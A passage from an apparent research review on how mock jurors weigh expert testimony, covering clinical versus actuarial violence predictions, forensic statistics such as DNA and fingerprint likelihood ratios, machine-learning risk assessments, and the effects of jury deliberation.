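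Cox reviews later experiments, which only partly support the theory. In 2007, Lieberman, Krauss and two colleagues used a judge's written instructions to prompt undergraduates to think in one mode or the other about a sexually violent predator case. Participants in the experiential mode again considered the man more dangerous after clinical than after actuarial testimony. However, women rated his risk as high regardless of the testimony or instructions.

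Krauss, McCabe and Lieberman also studied community members, who resemble real jurors more closely than students do. Clinical testimony made these participants more likely to favour confinement and more confident in their verdicts, whichever way of thinking they usually preferred. Like the students in 2001, they rated both kinds of testimony as equally scientific. Instructions to think analytically may therefore help in the moment, but a general preference for analysis did not protect people from the influence of clinical opinion.

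Experts often combine the two methods. Some adjust an actuarial estimate using their own judgment, a practice Nicholas Scurich and Daniel Krauss tested with mock jurors in a 2013 experiment. Others use guided professional judgment, in which the expert considers a set list of research-based risk factors but decides how to weigh them. In the 2007 experiment, participants in the experiential mode responded to guided judgment much as they did to purely clinical opinion. A final human judgment may therefore be enough to give testimony the appeal of clinical opinion, even when the testimony is based mostly on research.

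If analytic thinking leads jurors to give a formula more weight, deliberation might do the same, because jurors who have to give one another reasons cannot rely on impressions alone. But a clinician's vivid description is also easier to repeat in discussion than a statistical method, so the theory does not establish whether deliberation should increase or decrease the formula's weight. Krauss and Lee tested this with deliberating students in 2003.

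### How jurors read a number

A juror can also take a machine's output seriously and still misjudge how strong it is. FRStat, a fingerprint analysis program, reports its results as likelihood ratios. Rogers and Vanderplas describe a 2018 experiment in which Brandon Garrett, Gregory Mitchell and Nicholas Scurich gave mock jurors FRStat results ranging from 10 to 100,000. The jurors' estimates of the chance that the defendant had left the prints did not differ significantly across that range.

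Mock jurors should respond very differently to a likelihood ratio of 10 and one of 100,000. If the other evidence puts the prior odds that the defendant is the source at 1 to 100, the first ratio raises the probability to about 9% and the second raises it to 99.9%. Jurors who respond to both in the same way must be giving too much weight to the weak result, too little to the strong one, or both. They have deferred to the software's finding of a similarity and paid little attention to the degree of similarity.

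Wording can affect how people weigh a statistic even when the size of the number does not. In a 2001 experiment on DNA evidence, Jonathan Koehler gave some people the chance of a coincidental match as a probability, such as 0.1%, and others the same figure as a frequency, such as 1 in 1,000. Those who saw a probability were more likely to believe that the suspect was the source. Koehler then asked how many people in a population of 500,000 would match, which at a rate of 1 in 1,000 is 500. About 61% of the frequency group answered correctly, compared with 42% of the probability group. A frequency seems to make it easier to remember that other people would match too.

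Presenting a risk score without the number can be worse than including it. Palo Alto University's *Fairness, objectivity, and probability* summarises a 2019 experiment by Ashley Batastini and colleagues with 155 people who had served on real criminal juries. They heard an expert describe a defendant's result on the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, an actuarial tool, in one of six ways. These included a percentage chance of reoffending, the label "medium risk", a plan for managing the risk, and combinations of these.

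Former jurors who heard only the label or only the management plan severely overestimated the chance of violence. Those who heard a percentage mostly gave estimates close to it, and neither a bar chart nor an explanatory example from medicine changed their estimates. But when Batastini and colleagues asked about the risk of violence with no time limit, instead of over the period the expert had specified, participants overestimated it whichever format they had heard.

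This looks like considerable deference to the expert's number, but the six groups did not differ in the sentences they chose or in their views on releasing the defendant. With about 26 people per group, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. Batastini and colleagues also suggest that the seriousness of the crime may have outweighed the risk estimate.

### Does AI impress or worry people?

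The clearest sign that a machine's output can mislead people who judge alone comes from research on facial recognition. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* found that randomly assigned confidence scores changed how closely participants thought a face resembled the perpetrator's. This happened even though participants had better evidence in front of them: they could compare each pair of photographs side by side for as long as they liked. However, they did not hear a witness explain or defend the scores, and they did not weigh the match against other evidence to reach a verdict.

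*Artificial Intelligence and Jury Decision Making*, a student conference poster (Sanford, 2025), proposed an experiment closer to a trial. Participants would give a verdict after reading a transcript in which the main evidence was an eyewitness, a facial recognition match or physical evidence unrelated to the face. Sanford presented the design before recruiting participants, so the poster has no results.

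Other studies suggest that unfamiliar methods make people wary. In *Error Rates, Likelihood Ratios, and Jury Evaluation of Forensic Evidence*, Garrett, Crozier and Grady (2020) gave 897 mock jurors written testimony about either fingerprints or a novel technique for comparing voices. Participants were more sceptical of the voice comparison, and the odds of a guilty verdict were about seven times higher with fingerprints. If 20% had convicted on the voice evidence, for example, odds seven times higher would mean that about 64% convicted on fingerprints. Jurors' lifelong familiarity with fingerprints seems to have counted for more than the novelty of the voice technique.

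In *Hypothetical Courtroom*, a student conference talk, Hooper (2026) reported that mock jurors lost confidence in an expert after learning that the expert had used AI. Participants read about a defendant with psychopathy and rated the expert before and after the disclosure. Asking the same question twice can itself suggest that the new information should matter, so the procedure may have caused part of the drop. Lower confidence in the expert also does not necessarily mean different verdicts.

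Fine compared machine learning with human experts more directly in two online experiments. In the first, 361 Americans read that a jury had convicted a man of arson and that a neuroscientist had scanned his brain to assess his risk. The neuroscientist either interpreted the scans using personal expertise or entered them into a machine-learning program. The result was either low or high risk.

Participants rated the program as less ethical than the expert's judgment (3.75 against 4.48 on a nine-point scale) and were less willing to see it used in sentencing, but they did not consider it significantly less accurate or believable. A high-risk result raised their estimates of the chance that the man would reoffend from 6.31 to 7.05 on another nine-point scale, and this effect did not differ reliably between the program and the expert. So people seem to have used the program's result even when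 they disapproved of the program.

The punishments they recommended did not depend on the method either. But a high-risk result did not reliably increase punishment even when it came from the human expert, so the experiment cannot show which source people would follow when deciding on a punishment.

In Fine's second experiment, 447 people made bail decisions about three defendants. Each defendant came with a different kind of assessment, by a forensic psychologist, a scored checklist or a machine-learning program. Fine told participants that all three methods were 90% accurate and that each had classified the defendant as generally low risk. These were the average ratings:

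| | Psychologist | Checklist | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the method (1–9) | 5.39 | 5.45 | 5.28 |
| Ethics of the method (1–9) | 5.60 | 5.48 | 5.20 |
| Strength of recommendation for use | 72 | 64 | 54 |
| Dangerousness of the defendant (1–9) | 4.21 | 4.57 | 4.56 |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant, so the participants' objection to machine learning was mainly moral. They were slightly less reassured by a low-risk result when it came from the program or the checklist, but they were no more likely to deny bail. They set higher bail amounts after the machine-learning assessment than after the checklist, though not significantly higher than after the psychologist's. Fine suspects this odd pattern was a fluke.

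Psychologists call this reluctance algorithm aversion, the tendency to prefer a human forecaster even when an algorithm is more accurate. It fits the ethical objections in Fine's experiments better than the decisions. It also cannot fully explain why clinical testimony had more influence in the capital cases, because the actuarial tools involved no AI and participants rated them as scientific as clinical testimony.

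### Are jurors dazzled by computers?

These experiments offer little support for the claim that computers themselves dazzle jurors. Mock jurors gave less weight to actuarial predictions than to clinical ones, and they liked machine-learning assessments less than human ones. In experiments published in 2016, Koehler and colleagues found that the examiner's background and experience affected how strong jurors considered forensic evidence, but the sophistication of the technology did not. An algorithm may therefore gain much of its influence from the person who presents it, such as the credible examiner who endorsed every score in the bullet experiment.

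Images that add no information do not reliably sway people. Rogers and Vanderplas cite a memory experiment in which participants were more likely to believe they had fed an animal earlier if its name appeared with a photograph, although the photograph was no evidence that they had. But they also cite a series of mock-trial studies in which uninformative brain images did not affect jurors' judgments of a defendant's mental state.

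The more serious weakness is poor sensitivity to the strength of the evidence. People who are not especially impressed by software may still accept a weak result as readily as a strong one, as the fingerprint experiment suggests. They may also be readier to accept a result that confirms what they already think. In Fine's arson experiment, participants rated the accuracy of the assessment at 5.37 when it classified the defendant as high risk, but only 3.69 when it classified him as low risk, whether it came from the neuroscientist or the program. If all twelve jurors start out suspicious of the defendant, they may have little reason to question a high-risk score when they discuss it.

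## Mock juries deliberating over actuarial predictions of violence

In two experiments, groups of students discussed actuarial testimony in a Texas capital case for up to fifteen minutes. These experiments come closer than any other research to showing a jury debating a risk score.

### Fifteen minutes with a formula

In *Deliberating on Dangerousness and Death*, Krauss and Lee (2003) reused the case and testimony that Krauss and Sales had written for mock jurors working alone. The case included the defendant's confession and a criminal record modelled on those of men whom Texas capital juries had judged dangerous. Undergraduates received expert testimony based on either clinical opinion or an actuarial method. They rated the defendant's dangerousness, discussed the case in unmonitored groups, and then rated his dangerousness again.

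According to Cox, who reviews the experiment, the students favoured the clinical testimony, as the mock jurors working alone had. Actuarial testimony raised their ratings of dangerousness at first, but the ratings returned to baseline after the discussion. They also considered the experts less effective after discussion, whichever method the expert had used.

So deliberation seems to have removed the formula's influence altogether. It is hard to call this an improvement, because actuarial predictions are generally more accurate than clinical ones. If the students had become better at telling strong evidence from weak, the clinician should have lost more influence than the formula. A general drift towards leniency would not explain the pattern well either, since it should have lowered the ratings after both kinds of testimony. Cox describes a return to baseline only after actuarial testimony.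 However, Cox reports the direction of these changes and not their size, so the formula may have raised the ratings only slightly, leaving little influence for deliberation to remove.

### A clinician on one side and a formula on the other

Cox based a later experiment on *Coble v. State*, a case involving a disputed prediction of violence. In 2010, the Texas Court of Criminal Appeals ruled that the prosecution's clinical testimony about future danger did not meet the standard for scientific evidence. But the court let the death sentence stand because it saw no proof that the testimony had significantly influenced the jury.

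In the shortened version that participants read, Billie Coble has murdered his estranged wife's parents, tied up her three daughters and kidnapped her at gunpoint. A previous wife has accused him of beating her. But he has broken no rules in prison, where he leads Bible study and helps other inmates learn English.

Two psychiatrists, each with about 20 years' experience, had interviewed Coble for two to three hours. The prosecution's psychiatrist testified that Coble was a psychopath and highly likely to be violent again, while the defence's testified that he was not a psychopath and was unlikely to be violent. One psychiatrist relied on clinical experience. The other had also used two instruments, the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide and the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, a list of 20 traits that an evaluator scores from an interview and prison records. The psychiatrist who used the instruments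 testified for the defence in half the transcripts and for the prosecution in the other half.

If mock jurors gave the two methods equal weight, it would not matter which side the clinician testified for. If they trusted the clinician more, they should judge Coble more harshly when the clinician testified against him. The experiment therefore measures the relative weight jurors gave the two methods. It cannot show how much either expert changed their judgments, because every juror heard both.

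Cox analysed answers from 136 students at Texas A&M University and 123 adults who took part online. Only the students deliberated, in groups of six to twelve. Each student first read the case alone, chose between death and life without parole, and rated Coble. The group then had fifteen minutes to agree on a sentence. Afterwards, every student filled in the same forms again, whether or not the group had agreed. Cox also told participants to think either analytically or intuitively, but these instructions had no reliable effect on any outcome.

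### Votes that stayed put

Of the 133 students whose verdicts Cox counted, 101 initially voted for life and 32 for death. After discussion, 12 switched from life to death and nine from death to life, which left 98 votes for life and 35 for death. Chance could easily produce a shift of that size (p = 0.66).

About a quarter of the students initially favoured death, so a typical group of eight would have begun with six votes for life and two for death. A strong majority effect would have left few votes for death, but 23 of the 32 students who began on that side stayed there. Cox counted individual votes rather than group verdicts, so some students may have accepted a life sentence in the discussion without changing their own minds. Some groups may also have run out of time.

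Testimony type could still have had an effect, because the total combines both versions of the trial. Jurors swayed by the clinician would move towards death when the clinician testified for the prosecution and towards life when the clinician testified for the defence. If most of the 12 new death votes came from the first version and most of the nine new life votes came from the second, discussion would have increased the clinician's influence even though the total barely changed.

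### Psychopathy and danger moved in different directions

Cox did separate the two versions when comparing the students' ratings. These are the averages before and after discussion:

| | Clinician for the prosecution | Actuarial expert for the prosecution |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of another violent crime in prison (0–100) | 53.9 → 53.1 | 48.4 → 50.7 |
| Chance of another murder in prison (0–100) | 42.4 → 41.4 | 39.5 → 42.3 |
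| How psychopathic Coble is (0–100) | 70.2 → 74.6 | 64.7 → 60.1 |
| Total for 20 psychopathic traits (0–40) | 31.4 → 32.4 | 30.3 → 29.8 |

The overall psychopathy ratings changed most after discussion. They rose when the clinician had called Coble a psychopath and fell when the clinician had said he was not one, which widened the gap between the two versions from 5.5 points to 14.5 (p = 0.003). On this question, discussion made the students defer more to the clinician over the formula.

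The trait ratings suggest that the students may have been responding to interpersonal and emotional traits, such as lying, lack of remorse and lack of empathy. Their scores for these traits rose from 13.4 to 14.1 out of 16 when the clinician testified for the prosecution. Their scores for an antisocial lifestyle, including impulsiveness and juvenile delinquency, did not change reliably.

Cox suggests that jurors fit evidence into a story about the crime, and that a clinician's account is easier to work into that story than a test result. A group can then add to the story as it talks. The scripts fit this explanation. The prosecution's clinician described Coble as cavalier about his crime and without remorse. The defence's clinician described him as a desperate man who immediately regretted the murders and had since matured. The actuarial expert named the instruments, said research supported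 them and reported what they indicated, but said almost nothing about Coble himself.

That difference makes the result harder to interpret. The students may have preferred a human judgment to a formula, or they may have found more to discuss in the testimony that contained more facts about the defendant. An experimenter could distinguish between these explanations by having the actuarial expert describe the same lack of remorse and explain how it affected the score.

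The students' estimates of the danger of violence rose slightly after discussion when the actuarial expert had predicted violence, and fell slightly when the expert had predicted good behaviour. Their estimates for murder followed the same pattern, so all four changes were towards the actuarial prediction. The changes could be due to chance (p = 0.31 for violence and 0.22 for murder), but they give no sign that the clinician gained influence on the question Texas jurors must answer, and they do not support the idea that discussion generally favours clinicians.

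A changed view of Coble's personality could still affect his sentence. Cox reviews earlier research in which mock jurors who attributed more psychopathic traits to a defendant were more likely to support a death sentence. Yet studies of American prisons have found little or no relationship between scores on the Psychopathy Checklist and violence in custody. The discussion therefore had its clearest effect on jurors' view of Coble's personality, which can influence the sentence but is a weak guide to the danger the sentence is supposed to address.

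### Other explanations for the psychopathy shift

Cox had no comparison group of students who spent the fifteen minutes thinking alone and then rated Coble again. The online participants cannot serve as one because they gave only one set of ratings. Careless or inconsistent answers on the second form would not by themselves widen the difference in ratings between the two versions, but private reflection might, if it made people surer of an impression they had already formed of Coble.

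Cox also treated the students' second ratings as independent, although the 150 students recruited took part in groups of six to twelve, or 13 to 25 groups in all. If everyone in a group read the same version of the trial, an intraclass correlation of 0.2 with nine students per group would raise the p-value for the psychopathy shift from 0.003 to about 0.06. The smaller changes in trait scores would be even less certain.

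Cox screened participants much as a court screens a capital jury, but later in the process. The analysis excluded ten students who said they would never consider a death sentence or would always impose one after a murder conviction, and five who misunderstood basic facts of the case. The procedure did not keep these students out of the discussions, so their arguments may have influenced the students whose answers were analyzed.

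The students, whose average age was 18.5, may also have judged the case differently from a typical jury. Before discussion, they estimated a 51% chance of future violence, compared with 62% among the online adults, who were also more likely to choose death. A group of older adults might have started closer to an even split on the sentence, which would have made it easier for discussion to change the outcome.

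### Why the clinician had a smaller advantage at the start

Earlier experiments had found a clear preference for clinical testimony before any discussion. In Cox's full sample of 259, the average estimate of future violence was 59.6% when the clinician testified for the prosecution and 53.3% when the actuarial expert did. The gap narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06), and the choice of sentence did not depend on which side had the clinician. Cox describes these results as contradicting the earlier research, but that is too strong, because the gap runs in the same direction and a near miss on significance is not evidence of no effect.

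Several differences in design could have made the effect smaller. Krauss and Sales's participants first heard one expert, using one method, and then a challenge to that testimony. Cox's participants always heard a clinician and an actuarial expert contradict each other. Cox also wrote both kinds of testimony in similarly plain language, so that people would not reject the formula because they couldn't follow it. The two experts may have sounded so alike that many participants did not notice the difference in method. Participants' average ratings of how much the expert testimony had influenced them were almost identical for the two versions, at 24.90 and 24.89.

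Both features would reduce the contrast between a clinician and a formula, so they are more convincing explanations than the others Cox considers. One of those is that some earlier experiments used video instead of written testimony, but most studies in Bornstein's review that compared ways of presenting a trial found no significant difference. Cox also left out cross-examination, whose effects had varied between earlier experiments. Cox's defendant had a different criminal history from the one in the earlier materials, who had confessed.

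The plain language may have made the formula more persuasive than it would be in court. The Violence Risk Appraisal Guide lowers an offender's score for committing murder or having a female victim. These rules made its predictions more accurate in the sample its developers used, and both would lower Coble's score. Jurors who heard this might reasonably wonder what the instrument was measuring, and a sceptical juror could easily criticise it.

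The scripts also left out the risk score. *Applying the Rules of Evidence to Expert Testimony About Risk* (Slobogin, 2026) notes that actuarial instruments routinely give a numerical probability for the person assessed. Cox's actuarial expert said only that the likelihood of violence was high or low, so the students could not discuss what a particular percentage meant or whether it was high enough to justify a death sentence. The experiment therefore tests how groups respond to an expert who has used a formula more than how they interpret a risk score.

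### The overestimate that discussion left in place

After deliberating, the students still put Coble's chance of committing another violent crime in prison at about 52%, and his chance of committing another murder there at about 42%. Prison records suggest that both figures are far too high. Cox cites John Edens and colleagues, who studied 155 Texas inmates sentenced to death after experts testified that they would be dangerous. None had killed again, and only 5.2% had committed an assault that caused an injury needing more than first aid. The study covered only part of what could be a lifetime in prison, and the students were judging a wider range of violent crimes, but neither difference could plausibly explain a 42% estimate for murder.

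Fifteen minutes of discussion could hardly correct this error, because neither expert mentioned how often prisoners commit serious violence. Both also predicted violence in general, while the students had to estimate what Coble would do in prison. Slobogin argues that courts should exclude a prediction that does not address the legally relevant risk, or that is based on people too different from the defendant. A student may have raised the same objection, but Cox did not record the discussions, so there is no way to know.

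*Dangerousness and Expertise Redux* (Slobogin, 2006) argued that courts should let the defence use clinical or actuarial predictions but limit the government to actuarial testimony in its main case. Courts and juries are already strongly inclined to find a defendant dangerous, and the article cites evidence that they are more likely to take actuarial testimony "for what it is worth". Krauss and Lee's result complicates that argument, because students who had discussed actuarial testimony appeared to give it no weight. One of Cox's two versions matches Slobogin's proposal, with an actuarial expert for the prosecution and a clinician for the defence. In that version, discussion made Coble seem less psychopathic to the students, but they still thought he was about as likely as not to commit another violent crime in prison.

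## Mock juries deliberating over forensic science and technology

In *Science, Technology, or the Expert Witness*, Koehler, Schweitzer and colleagues (2016) describe two experiments in which they found that jurors respond to an examiner's experience but not to sophisticated technology. People decided alone in the first experiment and deliberated as juries in the second.

### The examiner mattered more than the equipment

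Koehler and his co-authors varied three features of an examiner's testimony. The technology was sophisticated or simple, the examiner was very experienced or inexperienced, and scientists had or had not tested the technique. Combining these features gave eight versions of a trial.

In the first experiment, members of the public read an online summary, about 700 words long, of either a sexual assault case with a bitemark or an attempted murder case with a fingerprint. They rated the evidence as stronger when scientists had validated the technique, but validation did not affect their judgments of guilt. The examiner's experience affected both the ratings and the judgments. In every version, most participants voted to acquit.

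For the second experiment, the researchers turned the fingerprint case into a video with a script of about 7,500 words. They showed it to groups of actual jurors or other adults eligible for jury service, who then deliberated. They chose this case partly because a match leaves room for argument about when the suspect touched the object. Technology again had no effect, and experience again made the evidence seem stronger, but this time scientific testing made no difference.

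Deliberation probably did not cause that last change. According to Palo Alto University's *Experience Trumps Science in Influencing Jurors*, which quotes the article at length, jurors' opinions of the evidence were much the same before and after discussion. A statement about testing may have stood out more in a 700-word summary than in a video ten times as long. Koehler and his co-authors suggest that people consider fingerprint comparison reliable as long as the right person does it, so they focus on the examiner. But experience and credentials do not predict accuracy well. The experiment cannot show which part of the examiner's background impressed jurors, because training, past cases and court appearances changed together.

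Jurors' opinions of the evidence were stable, but nearly one in five changed their verdict, almost always from guilty to not guilty. This shift fits the leniency asymmetry that MacCoun and Kerr described. It does not indicate better judgment, since jurors who had deliberated still gave a tested technique no more credit than an untested one. The researchers suspect that the first questionnaire had already prompted people to think the evidence through, leaving less for discussion to change. Real jurors do not fill in such a questionnaire, so deliberation might affect their opinions more.

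### How closely the technology resembled AI

Schweitzer (2021) calls the two kinds of technique "high tech" and "low tech" in *Jurors' Judgments About Forensic Identification Evidence, Arizona, 2011-2014*, an archived description of the research data. In both, an examiner used the technology, testified about the result and faced cross-examination.

Some machine-made evidence reaches juries in much the same way, as when a DNA analyst presents a software result to support an opinion. The experiment is a weaker guide to how juries would treat a system that reaches its own conclusion by a process no witness can fully explain. The researchers also did not present any of the evidence as AI-made, and the word "AI" could provoke reactions that better equipment does not, such as the ethical objections in Fine's experiments. The project dates from 2011 to 2014, years before chatbots made AI part of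 everyday life, so jurors today may have quite different expectations.

### What Arizona juries did with doubt and certainty

Schweitzer's archive covers three experiments with jury-eligible adults in Maricopa County, Arizona. The National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the US Department of Justice, supported them. The first experiment varied the same three features as the jury simulation and is evidently the same study, so it does not independently confirm the simulation's findings.

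All three followed the same procedure. Groups watched a 35- to 40-minute video of a fictitious trial, for either a rape in which the attacker bit the victim's shoulder or an attempted murder in which the attacker touched a mug. Participants then filled in a questionnaire, tried to reach a unanimous verdict as a group, and filled in a second questionnaire. Some had come to court in Phoenix for jury service and been turned away, and a market research firm recruited the others.

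Luther, an employee of the biotechnology company Promega, writes in the blog post *Demystifying the Thoughts of a Juror during Expert Testimony* that 876 people took part in groups of six to eight, with 32 different videos. That is about four juries per video. Schweitzer could combine videos that shared a feature, but still had far fewer verdicts than individual ratings to analyse. This may be why the examiner's experience strongly affected jurors' ratings of the evidence but, as Martin and Moore (2018) report in *Study of Juror Judgments*, did not seem to affect the juries' verdicts.

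In the second experiment, Schweitzer varied how certain the examiner sounded and whether there was also evidence pointing towards innocence. Luther reports that guilty verdicts were three times as frequent when the examiner called the defendant definitely the source as when the examiner called the evidence consistent with the defendant. The stronger wording did not show that the comparison was more accurate.

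The exculpatory evidence did not influence jurors at first, but it did after they deliberated. Martin and Moore say that it eventually mattered as much as the examiner's experience, but Schweitzer varied the examiner's experience in a different experiment, so the comparison is loose.

A general drift towards acquittal would not explain this result by itself, because it should have affected juries with and without the exculpatory evidence. One plausible explanation is that a few jurors saw why the evidence mattered and pointed this out to the rest, who then recognised it too. Majorities might also have enlarged an initial difference that was too small to detect. Either way, an experiment that ended with the first questionnaire would have missed the effect. A weakness in a software analysis could likewise have an effect that appears only after deliberation, if jurors have heard about the weakness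 in court and can see why it matters.

The third experiment varied whether the examiner conceded that forensic identifications can be wrong. This concession weakened the bitemark evidence but made the fingerprint evidence more credible. Schweitzer suspected that jurors already trusted fingerprints more. They may have taken the concession as a sign of honesty from the fingerprint examiner but as a warning about bitemark analysis. If so, telling jurors that a program sometimes makes mistakes could increase their trust in a familiar program and reduce their trust in a new one, regardless of the programs' error rates.

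Schweitzer (2015) concluded in *Communicating Forensic Science* that, across the project, jurors relied heavily on the examiner's experience and claimed certainty but appeared insensitive to scientific validation and to evidence that a technique produces errors. The third experiment suggests one reason to be cautious about the finding on errors: opposite reactions to bitemarks and fingerprints could cancel out in an overall average, making jurors look as if they had ignored the concession.

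### A dispute over two hairs

The largest of these studies is the mitochondrial DNA experiment in which people with reservations about science understood less. In *Testing the Effects of Selected Jury Trial Innovations on Juror Comprehension*, Dann, Hans and Kaye (2004) recruited 480 people who had reported for jury duty in Wilmington, Delaware, but were not needed that day. The participants formed 60 juries of eight, watched a 70-minute video of a bank robbery trial and discussed the contested DNA evidence.

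Police had found two hairs in the hood of a sweatshirt that the robber had thrown away. Their mitochondrial DNA, which lies outside the cell nucleus, matched the defendant's. A cell contains hundreds or thousands of copies of it, so a laboratory can analyse it when there is too little material for an ordinary DNA test. But people inherit it only from their mothers and share it with everyone in the same maternal line, so it cannot identify one individual.

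*Statistics in the Jury Box* (Kaye, Hans and colleagues, 2007) describes how the experts disagreed about the strength of the match. The prosecution's FBI expert had not found the profile among 5,071 samples in the bureau's database. He testified that only 1 in 5,072 white men would match, which excluded 99.98% of them and left about six possible sources in the area.

The defence expert said that this figure did not account for heteroplasmy, a condition in which one person carries two slightly different versions of the DNA, so that two of their hairs may not match. To avoid wrongly excluding such a person, the FBI does not treat a difference at a single position as an exclusion. The defence expert argued that the FBI should therefore count these near matches when it calculates how many people it could not exclude. The database contained nine near matches, which raised the figure to 10 in 5,072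 and the number of possible sources to about 57.

Every jury saw the same trial, so the experiment cannot show how much the DNA evidence raised the conviction rate, or whether deliberation increased that effect. It does show how jurors' understanding and opinions changed as they talked, but it had no comparison group of people who spent the same time thinking alone.

### Surer of guilt, but slower to convict

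Before deliberation, 48% of the jurors favoured a guilty verdict, 34% favoured acquittal, and the rest were unsure. Afterwards, 20 of the 60 juries convicted, 26 acquitted and 14 could not agree.

Jurors' average estimate of the probability that the defendant was the robber rose from 69% before discussion to 75% after it, and the median rose from 80% to 90%. Many who had started near 50% became more confident that he was guilty. The verdicts alone might suggest that discussion had weakened the case against him.

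The final individual votes help explain the difference. Of the 458 jurors whose votes and estimates Kaye and his co-authors plotted, 242 voted to convict and 216 to acquit. That was about a dozen more votes to convict and more than 50 more to acquit than in the first vote. A quarter of the jurors who voted to acquit still put the chance that the defendant was the robber at 90% or higher. They may have wanted more certainty before convicting, or gone along with a jury that did.

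A jury's verdict therefore doesn't reliably show how much its members deferred to the DNA result. After discussion, jurors were on average surer that the defendant was the robber, but an experimenter who recorded only verdicts might conclude that discussion had made them more sceptical of the science.

### What jurors learned and what they kept getting wrong

Jurors answered questions about the DNA evidence before and after deliberation. On the main scale, the average rose from 5.6 to 5.8 correct answers out of eight, which amounts to one extra correct answer for every five jurors. The increase was statistically significant but small, and it disappeared when Dann and his co-authors added two questions about probability. These are some of the results:

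| Statement | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Mitochondrial DNA comes from both parents (false) | 84% | 89% |
| The test compares about 600 positions (true) | 58% | 68% |
| A match means that both samples have the same sequence (true) | 59% | 66% |
| Mitochondria are inside the cell nucleus (false) | 70% | 67% |
| The evidence excludes at least 99% of the population (true) | 69% | 69% |
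| The evidence is irrelevant because other people could be the source (false) | 51% | 51% |
| There is about a 1% chance that someone else committed the crime (false) | 43% | 32% |

Discussion helped most with facts that jurors only had to remember. It did not reduce belief in the defence lawyer's argument that the match was irrelevant. That argument was mistaken because the match narrowed the pool from about 29,000 local men to 57, even on the defence expert's figures.

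The fall in correct answers to the last question looks worse, because agreeing with that statement suggests the prosecutor's fallacy. The prosecution had carefully avoided suggesting the fallacy, so jurors who committed it did so on their own. But Kaye and his co-authors explain that a juror could legitimately agree with the statement. If the other evidence had made guilt and innocence equally likely, a 1% chance of a coincidental match would reduce the probability of innocence to 1 in 101, or about 1%.

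Kaye and his co-authors tried to estimate how many jurors had really committed the fallacy before deliberation. Of the 330 jurors who agreed that the test excluded at least 99% of the population, 180 (55%) also agreed that there was a 1% chance that someone else was guilty. But 39% of those who rejected the 99% figure gave the same answer, so they must have reached it in another way. Subtracting 39% from 55% leaves an estimate of 16%. This assumes that the same share of both groups had other reasons for choosing 1%, which they admit is a big assumption. Some of the later fall in correct answers may likewise have come from jurors who became surer of guilt as they discussed the rest of the evidence.

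The questionnaire may also exaggerate how many jurors considered the match worthless. The recordings contain few clear statements of that view. More often, jurors argued that other possible sources left a reasonable doubt, which is defensible. One juror responded with a good informal explanation of how to combine a DNA match with other evidence, pointing out that the 57 men would not all be six feet tall, weigh 170 pounds and have a scar on the face.

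### The half-brother and heteroplasmy

The researchers had planted a false lead by having the defendant mention a half-brother who lived nearby. The two had different mothers, so the half-brother would not be expected to share the defendant's mitochondrial DNA. Neither the experts nor the lawyers pointed this out.

Hans, Kaye and colleagues (2007), in *Science in the Jury Box*, found that juries worked out for themselves that the half-brother could be ruled out. All but three juries mentioned him, usually while discussing the mother's side of the family. One juror explained, "I eliminated the brother because they don't have the same mother", and the others readily accepted such explanations. After deliberation, 90% of jurors correctly ruled him out.

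Jurors had more trouble with heteroplasmy. The prosecutor told them that it was irrelevant because nobody had shown that the defendant had it. That was wrong, because the defence expert's point was about how many other men the FBI would have failed to exclude. About two-thirds of the jurors answered a question about this correctly after deliberation, but in several juries someone repeated the prosecutor's mistake and another member agreed. One juror said that the defendant's lack of heteroplasmy "kind of washes away a lot of the defense case". Another dismissed the near matches for the same reason, then returned to "the 99.98% that it was from him". That juror committed the prosecutor's fallacy by treating the share of men the test would exclude as the probability that the defendant was the source.

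The two issues differed in how easily jurors could check each other's reasoning. Both experts had explained maternal inheritance, and jurors only had to apply it to a family relationship that everyone understands. Before discussion, 84% of jurors already knew the rule. A juror trying to correct the mistake about heteroplasmy had to remember how the FBI decides whom to exclude, connect that rule to the calculation, and explain an unfamiliar idea to people who had heard a simpler version from the prosecutor. These differences fit the conditions under which Laughlin and Ellis expected a correct minority to persuade a group.

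But the half-brother example is not strong evidence that one well-informed juror can correct the rest, since most of the jury probably began with the right answer. The table of answers looks much like what majority influence would produce. The largest gains came on questions that most jurors had answered correctly at the start. Jurors were almost evenly divided on whether the match was irrelevant, and they remained so after deliberating. The one statement that most jurors failed to answer correctly before deliberation is also the one on which they did much worse afterwards. A few questions do not fit this pattern. For example, most jurors began with the correct answer about the cell nucleus, but slightly fewer gave it after deliberation.

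### When a knowledgeable juror helps

Discussion still gave some jurors knowledge they lacked. Hans reports that jurors with less formal education, who had understood the evidence less well at the start, benefited most. Hans also reviews research on 50 real civil juries in Arizona, in which jurors who understood the evidence better helped the others and tended to have the most influence.

That influence can be a problem if the other jurors cannot judge what the expert juror tells them. In one Delaware jury, a research scientist said that the FBI's percentages might change if it had tested 10,000 people instead of 5,000. This was true, and another juror said more bluntly that 5,000 was "nothing" compared with the population of the United States. But a random sample of 5,000 is more informative than that remark implies. When a profile does not appear in a random sample of 5,071 people, a standard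 approximation puts the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval for its frequency at 3 in 5,071. That upper limit would mean about 17 exact matches in a local population of 29,000 men, compared with the prosecution's estimate of six.

The more serious objection was that the database might not represent the town. The FBI had not selected its samples at random, and one juror suggested that a few large families might have lived in the area for generations, which could make the profile more common there. The other jurors could check this reasoning without trusting the speaker's qualifications, which is harder to do when a scientist simply says a sample is too small.

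A mistaken belief is harder to correct when it sounds like something an expert might have said. One juror claimed that mitochondrial DNA testing was inaccurate because the samples were prone to contamination. The prosecution's expert had acknowledged the risk but described the laboratory's precautions, and the defence expert had not alleged contamination. Other jurors recalled the precautions correctly, and the subject rarely came up. Even so, about a quarter of jurors said after deliberation that contamination was at least somewhat likely. Jurors who had learned about contamination from news stories might have kept their doubts to themselves, so the others had no chance to address them.

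Education does not guarantee impartiality either. Hans cites a study of climate change in which people with greater scientific knowledge interpreted evidence in a more biased way. A scientifically trained juror who already favours a verdict may therefore be persuasive but selective about the evidence. Hans also reviews two mock-jury studies by Amanda Nicholson Bergold and Margaret Bull Kovera, in which members of diverse juries made high-quality contributions more often than members of other juries. A jury with a wider range of backgrounds may be more likely to challenge a confident speaker.

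### Notes, questions, checklists and notebooks

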